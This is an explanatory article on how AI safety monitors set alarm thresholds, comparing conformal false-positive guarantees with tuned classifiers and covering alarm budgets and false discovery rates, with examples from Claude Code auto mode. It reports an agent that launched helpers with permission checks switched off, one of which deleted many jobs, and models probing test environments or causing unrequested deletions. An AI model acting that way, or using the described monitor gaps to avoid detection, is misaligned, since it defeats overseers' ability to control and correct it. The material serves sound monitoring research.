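# Safety monitors with guaranteed false-positive rates versus learned classifiers

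## What a safety monitor does and what a false-positive guarantee promises

A safety monitor is a program that examines what an AI system or its user does and raises an alarm when something looks harmful. Developers attach monitors to chatbots and to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software. Every monitor misses some harmful cases and raises alarms on some harmless ones. To keep false alarms rare, a developer can take a classifier, a model that sorts cases into harmful and harmless, and tune its alarm threshold until the results on validation data look good. Alternatively, the developer can set the threshold with a statistical procedure that is proven, under stated assumptions, to keep the false-alarm rate on harmless cases at or below a chosen level. Many systems combine the two approaches.

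### The parts of a monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor takes over approving commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Before the agent runs a shell command, fetches a web page or changes files outside the project, a second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to block the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from this model so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the monitor blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human decides. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor has been on by default for most individual and team subscribers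 since August 2026.

A monitor of this kind has a score for each case (higher means more suspicious), a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and a response to the alarm. In auto mode the score is a yes or no, and the threshold is implicit in the prompt, which instructs the first of two checking stages to err towards blocking. Other designs keep the score and threshold separate, so the user can choose the threshold. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the transcript of a finished task and rated it from 1 to 10 for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that humans did not intend. The ten-point scale did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to be rare.

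How disruptive a false alarm is depends on how the system responds to it. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, whereas a monitor that ended the session at every alarm would be hard to tolerate at the same error rate. The unit on which alarms are counted matters as much. Auto mode raises alarms on single commands, while Storf and colleagues scored whole tasks. If 0.4% of harmless commands triggered an alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless task with 100 checked commands would trigger at least one alarm about 33% of the time.

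### Counting the errors

Anthropic ran the auto-mode monitor on 10,000 real commands from its own employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The table applies those two rates to an invented stream of 10,000 benign and 100 harmful commands.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign commands | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
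| Harmful commands | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Total | 123 | 9,977 | 10,100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that set off an alarm, here 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, here 83%. Some work, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built from language models, reports the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that set off no alarm, here 17%. Precision is the share of alarms set off by harmful cases, here 83 of 123, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here about 1%.

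The first two rates are each calculated from one row of the table. Precision combines counts from different rows, so it changes with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same. With one harmful command for every 10,000 benign ones, the monitor would still raise 40 false alarms but would catch an average of 0.83 harmful commands, so its precision would be 2%.

The false-positive rate is also known more precisely than the miss rate, because it was measured on ten thousand commands and the miss rate on only 52 dangerous actions. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Harmful examples are usually scarcer than benign ones, which is one reason statistical guarantees concentrate on benign cases.

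Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes, and the area under it measures how well the score ranks harmful cases above benign ones. Storf and colleagues counted only the part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 20%, because reviewers could not handle more alarms than that. Even this limit is generous, since a 20% rate would produce 2,000 false alarms from the benign commands in the table.

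Placing a monitor on the curve requires its false-positive rate as well as its detection rate, since a monitor that blocked every command would detect 100% of the dangerous ones. In the study that preceded the August launch, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6%. Anthropic published that result without a false-positive rate alongside it.

### The alarm as a hypothesis test

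In statistical terms, a monitor tests a null hypothesis each time it makes a decision. A null hypothesis is the assumption that stands unless there is enough evidence against it. Here it is that the case is benign, and raising an alarm rejects it. A false alarm is a type I error (rejecting a true null hypothesis), and a miss is a type II error (failing to reject a false one).

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that a test based on probability could show whether any single hypothesis was true. They looked instead for a rule of behaviour under which, in the long run, "we shall not be too often wrong". Their example works like a monitor. It calculates a number *x* from the observations and rejects the hypothesis if *x* exceeds a fixed *x*₀. With a suitable *x*₀, the rule rejects a true hypothesis no more than, say, once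 in a hundred times, but it does not show whether a particular rejection is correct.

Capping the false-positive rate requires knowing only the distribution of benign scores. If benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. With the same threshold and guarantee, the monitor detects 75% of harmful cases if their scores have the same spread around a mean of 3, but only 9% if their mean is 1. A device that raised an alarm at random on 1% of cases would also meet the limit, and would detect 1% of harmful cases.

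Neyman and Pearson made the same point with a diagram of four rejection regions, all equally likely to contain an observation when the null is true. Choosing among them requires a specific alternative hypothesis, and the best region contains the observations that are most probable under the alternative relative to the null. Someone building a safety monitor seldom knows the distribution of harmful behaviour, so they have to measure the detection rate experimentally.

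A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the observed one. A conformal p-value estimates this probability from the new score's rank among the scores of a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases held out of training. If 19 of 1,999 benign calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(1,999 + 1), or 0.01. A monitor that flags every case with a p-value of 0.01 or less has a false-positive rate of at most 1% if the assumptions below hold.

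*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rejects reading a p-value of 0.01 as a 99% chance of harm. In the rare-harm case above, for example, 98% of the alarms were false even though the false-positive rate was 0.4%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) defines the null hypothesis as the new case coming from the same distribution as a reference data set, which is narrower than the case being harmless. In a monitor, "benign" therefore means "like the cases that somebody labelled benign", and a harmless request of an unfamiliar kind may not qualify.

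### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Machine-learning researchers call a score calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are harmful. Statisticians who work on monitors also use "calibrating a threshold" to mean choosing one that keeps the false-positive rate below a bound. A monitor can have a calibrated score and still use a threshold that lets the false-positive rate exceed the bound.

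A monitor's false-positive rate can change even when its scores stay perfectly calibrated. Suppose a monitor gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and raises an alarm above 0.5. On Monday it scores 1,000 messages. Of the 100 that get 0.8, 80 are harmful, and of the 900 that get 0.1, 90 are harmful, so both scores match the frequencies exactly. Of the 830 benign messages, 20 set off an alarm, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. On Tuesday 500 messages get 0.8, of which 400 are harmful, and 500 get 0.1, of which 50 are harmful. Both scores still match the frequencies, but 100 of the 550 benign messages set off an alarm, a false-positive rate of 18%. Because the 0.8 score is calibrated, 20% of the *alarms* are false on both days, but the false-positive rate is the share of benign messages that set off an alarm.

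Bista and colleagues compared the two kinds of calibration on an email filter with a target false-positive rate of 1%. One scorer was the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which they prompted for the probability that an email was phishing. A threshold tuned on validation data gave a false-positive rate of 4.0% on new emails. Two standard methods for improving probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, left it at 4.0%. A conformal threshold reduced it to 0.8% but also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%.

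Coarse scores probably explain the size of that overshoot better than bad luck does. The model gave only eleven distinct scores, so the false-positive rate could change only in jumps, and the validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to reveal a true rate of 4%. BERT, a smaller language model trained on the task, gave 1,176 distinct scores, and its ordinary tuned threshold had a false-positive rate of 0.8%. A tuned threshold can perform well, but it doesn't provide a bound on the false-positive rate in advance.

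### What the guarantee assumes and how far it reaches

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that calibration cases and new benign cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. With 99 calibration cases and one new benign case, each of the hundred is then equally likely to have the highest score. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds all 99 therefore has a 1-in-100 chance of doing so on a benign case. This holds regardless of how the score works or how it is distributed, provided the developer fixes the score before calibrating.

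The exchangeability assumption is easy to break. A threshold calibrated on commands from a company's own engineers may not suit its customers, whose harmless commands differ. Successive steps of one task are not exchangeable either, because their order carries information. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the same warning about data that arrive over time.

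Even when exchangeability holds, the 1-in-100 figure is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. Write *t* for the threshold that a calibration set produces, FPR(*t*) for the false-positive rate it leads to, and α for the target. The average guarantee is

E[FPR(*t*)] ≤ α,

where E stands for the average over possible calibration sets. The high-probability guarantee is

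P(FPR(*t*) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small share of calibration sets, such as 5%, for which the developer accepts that the bound may fail.

A monitor's false-positive rate with one calibration set can be well above the average over all possible sets. For the rule with 99 calibration cases, and assuming independent cases without tied scores, the average rate is exactly 1%, but 37% of possible calibration sets lead to a rate above 1%, and 14% to a rate above 2%. A company has only one calibration set, so a guarantee about the average doesn't ensure that its own rate is at most 1%. Bates and colleagues raise this objection and construct p-values with the stronger guarantee. Bista and colleagues found similar variation in the email data. With 100 calibration emails and the BERT scorer, the mean false-positive rate was 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails,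 the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points.

A threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within a limit on sample data often exceeds that limit on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold whose observed false-positive rate was no more than 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true rate above 5%, and cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did not help. A guarantee on the average false-positive rate would still leave many of these violations. Only a high-probability guarantee limits how often they occur, but it requires a stricter threshold, which lowers detection, and typically a larger calibration set.

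Neither guarantee applies separately to each group of users, so a monitor with an overall false-positive rate of 1% may flag 10% of the harmless messages in a less common language.

### Origins

These methods are older than the systems they now monitor. The 1933 paper by Neyman and Pearson distinguished two types of error and proposed capping the rate of one while minimising the other. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, extended testing to observations that arrive one by one, where the tester may stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out conformal prediction in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and Bista and colleagues trace the guarantee behind their p-values to that book. The high-probability version of the guarantee comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, the field of Tong and colleagues.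 *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) acknowledges this origin and applies thresholds with this guarantee to monitors that use a language model's internal activations.

### Where the two approaches differ

The statistical layer accepts any score, including one from a trained classifier. Classifiers and guarantees are therefore not quite alternatives, since the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, which can be applied to a classifier's scores. The layer also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. Bista and colleagues point out that someone who already had the labels of the test emails could pick a raw threshold that reproduced the conformal decisions exactly. The procedure finds such a threshold beforehand, using only benign cases.

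How many failures a monitor detects still depends on the score it uses. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tried to flag wrong solutions as a language model worked through mathematics problems. They applied the same calibration methods to two scores, one from a separate model trained to check each step and the other from the solver's own confidence in its words. With a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, the trained checker caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's confidence caught about half.

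A developer must still choose a kind of threshold and a kind of score, and can combine either threshold with either score. A tuned threshold is one that did well on validation data, while a certified threshold is one selected by a rule with a stated error bound. Scores differ in what they measure. Storf and colleagues selected their monitor's prompts on 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of them showing scheming, so its score reflects known examples of harm. Bates and colleagues study scores from models trained only on normal data, which measure departure from that data. Such a score needs no examples of harm and may detect a kind of harm that nobody anticipated, but it also uses some of its permitted false alarms on behaviour that is merely unusual.

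## Setting the alarm budget

A developer whose monitor produces a score must still decide how many false alarms reviewers and users can tolerate. That number, the alarm budget, determines which thresholds are worth considering. When harm is rare, the budget often requires a false-positive rate well below the 1% or 5% at which researchers tend to test monitors.

### Why the false-positive rate decides the workload

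Suppose a system handles a million tasks, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 80 of the harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 999,900 benign tasks produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms are real. At a rate of 0.05%, they produce about 500 false alarms, and almost 14% of all alarms are real.

Write π for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

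precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Even catching all 100 harmful tasks would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0% at a 1% false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be real, *f* has to fall to about π*d*, which is 0.008% here.

The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson (1999) applied it to programs that search for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He argued that, contrary to earlier belief, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such programs. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he warned that useful precision may require a false-alarm rate too low to attain.

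The 14% figure is based on the optimistic assumption that the monitor still detects 80 harmful tasks after the developer raises the threshold. The table compares this assumption with a simple model in which benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, spaced so that a 1% false-positive rate gives 80% detection.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision if 80 detected | Detected in the normal model | Precision in the normal model |
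|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% | 53 | 5.0% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 14% | 45 | 8.3% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 62% | 23 | 32% |

In the model, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% removes 95% of the false alarms but loses 35 of the 80 detections. Anthropic saw a similar tradeoff in auto mode, where a second, more careful check cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

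### Choosing the alarm unit

A budget of "1% false alarms" has no definite meaning until the developer says 1% of what. Suppose a monitor checks every step of a task and wrongly flags a benign step with probability *p*. It stays silent on one step with probability 1 − *p*, and on *n* independent steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm during the task is therefore

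1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and ten steps, this is 40.1%. With twenty steps it is 64.2%.

If the errors are not independent, the task's false-positive rate depends on how they cluster, but it always lies between *p* and min(1, *np*). The lower limit holds because the first step alone raises a false alarm with probability *p*. The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. For ten steps at 5%, the rate is between 5% and 50%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* concludes that two monitors with identical error rates on single steps can create quite different workloads for the people who review tasks, and that more step-level test data won't reveal the difference.

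A developer can run the calculation backwards to divide a task's false-positive budget among its steps. If the rate for a 50-step task must stay within 1%, the bound without independence allows 1%/50, or 0.02% per step. Assuming independence raises this only to 0.0201%, so there is little reason to rely on that assumption at budgets this small. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is now the number of calibration cases, so a threshold of 0.02% requires at least 4,999 benign calibration steps. Alternatively, the developer can give each task the score of its most suspicious step and calibrate on whole tasks.

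The right unit depends on whom the alarm affects. A reviewer who opens a transcript after one alarm will usually see the others in it, so three alarms in one task take little more time to review than one, but a user whose agent stops three times is interrupted three times. The unit also changes the base rate. If each of the million tasks has 50 steps and each harmful task contains one harmful step, only one step in 500,000 is harmful.

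Errors on neighbouring steps tend to cluster. An odd but harmless project may set off a monitor repeatedly, while most projects never do. Auto mode calls a human after three blocks in a row. If the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign commands and its errors were independent, any run of three benign commands would have about a 1-in-16-million chance of causing a needless call. But after a block the agent looks for another way to do the same job, and a monitor that wrongly blocked the first command may well block the next two. Nearly all needless calls would come from such clusters, and the 0.4% figure doesn't measure how common they are.

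Session-level figures also need care, because they don't separate useful blocks from false ones. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if a monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign commands, independently, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked commands would include a block even if every command were harmless.

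### From reviewer hours to a false-positive rate

Suppose the million tasks arrive over a week, the monitor detects 80 harmful ones, and a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewing the alarms takes 1,680 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 42 people. At 0.05%, it takes 97 hours. The rate can also be set from the staff available. Two reviewers with 30 hours each can handle 360 alarms. If 80 of those are real, 280 can be false, so the false-positive rate can be at most 0.028%.

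At this scale, small errors in the false-positive rate add a lot of work. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the true false-positive rate is 1.5% instead of the intended 1%, analysts have about 250 more legitimate emails to read each day. In their simulation with 2% phishing, replacing a tuned threshold on their BERT scorer with a conformal one reduced false alarms by 25 per 10,000 emails, from 83 to 58. The 95% interval for the reduction is 10 to 43, which is above zero but wide enough to leave the size of the reduction uncertain.

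Review work grows with traffic, so a service that doubles in size must halve its false-positive rate or double its reviewers. But at a 1% rate, someone who runs 100 benign tasks a month gets an average of one false alarm in that time, however many users the service has. A 1% rate may therefore be tolerable if each alarm triggers an automatic pause that users can lift themselves, but unworkable if a central team has to read every alarm.

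OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause of this kind for a model that works alone for long periods. A monitor follows the whole course of a task and can pause the session when the model seems to be getting around a restriction. It alerts the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but does not report the number of interruptions. Because users review the alarms, the budget depends largely on how many interruptions they will tolerate.

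Anthropic uses a harsher response when it evaluates unreleased models. If a monitor detects an attempt to probe or escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A false alarm wastes a test run, which the developer can repeat.

Reviewers' attention is limited as well as their hours, because people who see many harmless prompts stop looking closely. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In its study, paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, reviewers of the 80 detected tasks would recognise about 14 while fresh and 4 when tired. Specialists should do better, since the testers were busy with a coding exercise and didn't know what the study measured. Still, these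 results give reason to doubt that the last alarm of the day gets the same attention as the first, which a budget based on minutes per alarm assumes.

The number of false alarms limits what kind of oversight is possible. At 10,000 a week, either another program has to examine every alarm or the response has to be minor enough to apply without review. At 500, a small team can skim each flagged transcript. Experts who need an hour or more to reconstruct what an agent did can review perhaps a few dozen alarms a week, which at a million tasks a week requires a false-positive rate of a few thousandths of a percent.

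### How many alarms developers report

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use has a budget of about that size. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, reports that researchers manually review about 50 trajectories (complete records of an agent's work) a week. Language models read the traffic first, and a second stage filters out false positives.

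The monitors cover all the extended-reasoning outputs from common agent systems, 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of certain other tool-use traffic, and 0.02% of the remainder. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Even a perfect monitor would catch an average of one in 500 harmful cases there. If there were ten harmful cases, the chance of catching any of them would be 2%. Sampling reduces the workload at any threshold, but it also limits the share of harmful cases that monitors can detect, however good their scores are.

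After those incidents, Anthropic ran a much larger search, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, such as public IP addresses. This first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed them in a second pass. Internet access is often harmless, so a flag did not imply that the model had misbehaved. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. A filter this broad is practical only if a machine reviews the flagged transcripts, because people would have needed 153,000 hours to review them at one minute each.

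A low number of alarms isn't necessarily reassuring either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, a misapplied setting disabled both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging of flags for roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later ran a language model over the transcripts it had kept. According to ai.rud.is, 62 flagged transcripts remained after excluding those from deliberate safety testing. These were easy to review, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. But that result is only as reliable as the monitor's detection rate on this kind of traffic, which can't be determined from the number of alarms.

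For ordinary users, the closest thing to a published precision figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval. Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that permit such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages are low estimates of the pipeline's precision, because some of the other flags will have correctly identified milder or different harms.

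When alarms exceed capacity, reviewers fall behind or become careless, and Anthropic experienced both in spring 2026. Its automated checks flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and a person had to decide each case. Anthropic says that faults began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. Precision calculated from reviewers' verdicts can be too low because it counts such flags as false alarms.

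### Bounding the share of alarms that are false

Reviewers may care less about the false-positive rate than about the share of alarms that turn out to be false. Statisticians call the expected value of that share the false discovery rate (FDR). If *R* is the number of alarms in a batch and *V* the number of false ones,

FDR = E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)],

where the maximum makes the share zero when there are no alarms. In the million-task case, a 1% false-positive rate leaves 99% of the alarms false. To hold that share to 10% with 80 real alarms, the monitor could raise about nine false ones, a false-positive rate of 0.0009%.

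The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues set out for conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, where α is the target FDR, and flags the *k* cases with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that a p-value cut-off of *t* flags at most about *mt* benign cases. If it flags *k* cases in total, the estimated share of false alarms is *mt*/*k*, and keeping this at or below α requires *t* ≤ *k*α/*m*.

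Take 1,000 cases a day and a target of 10%, so that the limit rises by 0.0001 with each rank. The smallest p-values on an invented day might be these:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | no |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | no |
| 6 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 | no |

If every later case also exceeds its limit, the procedure flags the first four, including the second, which missed its own limit.

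To flag exactly five cases, the procedure needs a fifth p-value of 0.0005 or less. Since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), the developer needs at least 1,999 benign calibration cases. With exactly 1,999, the monitor flags either no cases or at least five. A harmful case that scored far above every calibration score would get a p-value of 0.0005, which exceeds the first-rank limit of 0.0001, so the monitor would not flag it unless at least four other cases also scored above every calibration score. Flagging one case alone requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. When harm is rare and serious, this is a strong reason not to use the procedure with a small calibration set.

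Another difficulty is that all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every new case looks more unusual than it should. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main obstacle to using standard FDR methods. Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of any two benign cases have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2). That is tiny, but its effects can add up in tests that assume independence, such as Fisher's method, which pools all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any unusual case. They showed that with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a Fisher test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5% in large samples, and that the rate exceeds 70% for about one calibration set in ten.

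Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR when the p-values share a calibration set, because the sharing makes them positively dependent. The proof requires the benign cases to be independent of one another and of the calibration data, which ten messages from one user might not be. A variant based on e-values, measures of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, controls the FDR under any dependence. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used this variant to check patterns of behaviour that language models claimed to have found in other models. It reduced the FDR from between 40% and 95% to about the 10% target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. They were auditing models, not screening daily traffic, so the loss may differ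 for a monitor.

The FDR guarantee on conformal p-values is also an average over calibration sets. The high-probability p-values of Bates and colleagues give a stricter guarantee but require more calibration data. With 1,000 calibration cases and a guarantee that may fail for 10% of calibration sets, one version of these p-values raises the smallest attainable value from 0.001 to 0.0046. By the same formula, reaching 0.0005 would take about 9,200 calibration cases, compared with 1,999 for standard conformal p-values.

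When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even if the FDR bound holds. On a day with no harmful cases, any alarm makes the false share 100%, so a 10% FDR target allows the monitor to raise alarms on up to one such day in ten. If harm occurs on one day in 100, reviewers could face about ten days with only false alarms for each day with a real one, although the FDR never exceeds 10%. The bound is an average over all days, including those with no alarms, so it does not ensure that 90% of the alarms collected over a year are real.

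Whether the procedure flags a case depends on the other p-values in the batch, so it suits a nightly review of logs better than a monitor that must block a command within seconds. Some versions handle cases one at a time as they arrive, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative because they decide without seeing later p-values. For immediate blocking, a fixed threshold with a bounded false-positive rate is simpler.

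### Reviewing the highest scores

A team with a fixed number of review hours can skip the threshold and review the *k* highest scores each day. This needs no calibration data and caps the number of daily false alarms at *k*, however much the traffic changes. With *k* = 50 and a million tasks a day, at most 0.005% of benign tasks reach a reviewer. A lone case with an extreme score, which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure might not flag, goes to the top of the list.

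The drawback is that the list always has *k* entries. The team reads 50 transcripts even on a day when nothing harmful happens, which may affect its attention, as the Claude Code study suggests. On a day with 500 harmful tasks, it sees at most 10% of them. A high rank is also weak grounds for an automatic response, because some transcript ranks first even when nothing is wrong.

Combining the list with a certified threshold partly solves this problem. The team reviews its *k* cases every day and also counts the cases above the threshold to see whether the day is unusual. If the threshold allows an average of five false alarms a day and 60 cases exceed it, either harm has increased or the benign traffic has changed. Either is a reason to find more reviewers for that day.

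### Matching the response to the alarm

The budget for false alarms can depend on what each alarm does. When auto mode's separate check for hostile instructions finds something suspicious in a web page or file, it adds a warning to what the agent reads and lets the agent continue. A false alarm there does almost no harm, so the check can raise many more of them than a monitor that stops work. Bista and colleagues apply the same idea with p-value bands whose responses range from clearing an email to blocking it.

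A developer can decide which alarms should trigger each response by weighing the harm prevented against the burden of false alarms. A monitor with a precision of 0.8% raises about 125 false alarms for each harmful task it detects, so it is worth running only if preventing that harm justifies handling all of them. At 14% precision, the number falls to about 6. If each alarm takes an hour of expert review, 125 hours of false alarms would be hard to justify to prevent the deletion of a scratch file, but easy to justify to prevent the theft of a company's source code. These ratios are averages over all of a monitor's alarms. The alarms that a developer adds by lowering the threshold have lower scores, and a smaller share of them will usually be real.

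Rules can account for severity directly. Anthropic holds that auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A false alarm here is more disruptive than one that only requires a retry, but Anthropic accepts this because a leak is irreversible. The disruption would not be justified for actions that a user can undo.

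Waiting is another graded response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem: acting on every signal wastes effort, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on a waiting time. Waiting lets evidence build up, which suits a suspicious account that sends many small requests, but it is the wrong response to a command that would delete a database.

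### Checking cases that raised no alarm

Reviewers can't learn about the harmful cases a monitor missed by studying its alarms, however carefully. To estimate how many it missed, someone has to examine a sample of cases that raised no alarm. The usual sources of test data don't replace this sample. For example, Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on 52 dangerous actions, which it collected from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and a monitor may do worse on those.

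Simple random checks are a weak way to find missed harm because it is so rare. In the million-task case at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 999,420 tasks raise no alarm, and 20 of them are harmful. If reviewers check 1,000 of these tasks at random, they have a 2% chance of finding even one harmful task. If they find none, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed harm is about 0.3%, which is still compatible with almost 3,000 missed harmful tasks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, they would need to check roughly 140,000 tasks.

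Reviewers can find more misses by checking more of the tasks that score just below the threshold. If the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged tasks contain 15 of the 20 misses, a random 1,000 of them would contain 1.5 on average, compared with 0.02 in a random 1,000 from all unflagged tasks. Because the reviewers check a tenth of the group, each miss they find represents an estimated ten in the group. They must still check some low-scoring tasks, because a sample taken only from near the threshold would never include a kind of harm that doesn't raise the score at all.

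A modest random sample is still useful for finding large failures. If a software fault stopped the monitor from flagging anything in a category where 2% of requests were harmful, 150 random checks in that category would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request. These checks take little reviewer time compared with a backlog of false alarms, and they are the only part of the budget that can reveal that the monitor has stopped working.

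No sample can include activity that nobody recorded. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The agent started helpers with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

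## Obtaining a score from a trained classifier

The number of harmful cases a monitor detects within its alarm budget depends on its score. Monitors for language models usually get their scores from a language model fine-tuned to classify text, a general language model prompted to judge it, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input.

### Three kinds of learned score

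Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. *OpenClawBench* (2026) presents a benchmark of mistakes in agents' work and fine-tunes a 12-billion-parameter model on 9,809 records of agents' tasks. The fine-tuned model beat a prompted GPT-5.4 for every agent tested, on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. It gives each task a single label after the task has finished, so it can't interrupt one that is going wrong.

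A fine-tuned classifier can score text as a model generates it if its developers train it to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the answer partway. Each token requires a full pass through the classifier, which takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations for a classifier with 4 billion parameters.

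A prompted language model needs no training data, and a developer can change what it looks for by editing the prompt. It tends to be expensive, because the model is usually large and its instructions can be long. Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuned classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku cost less and added fewer refusals on real traffic than any of three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. Prompted models are also slow. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports delays of 556 to 734 milliseconds for them, compared with 32 for a small model built to check agents' plans. A developer who wants to score an unfinished answer has to call the model again whenever more text appears, so prompted models are better suited to finished messages and single actions, as in auto mode.

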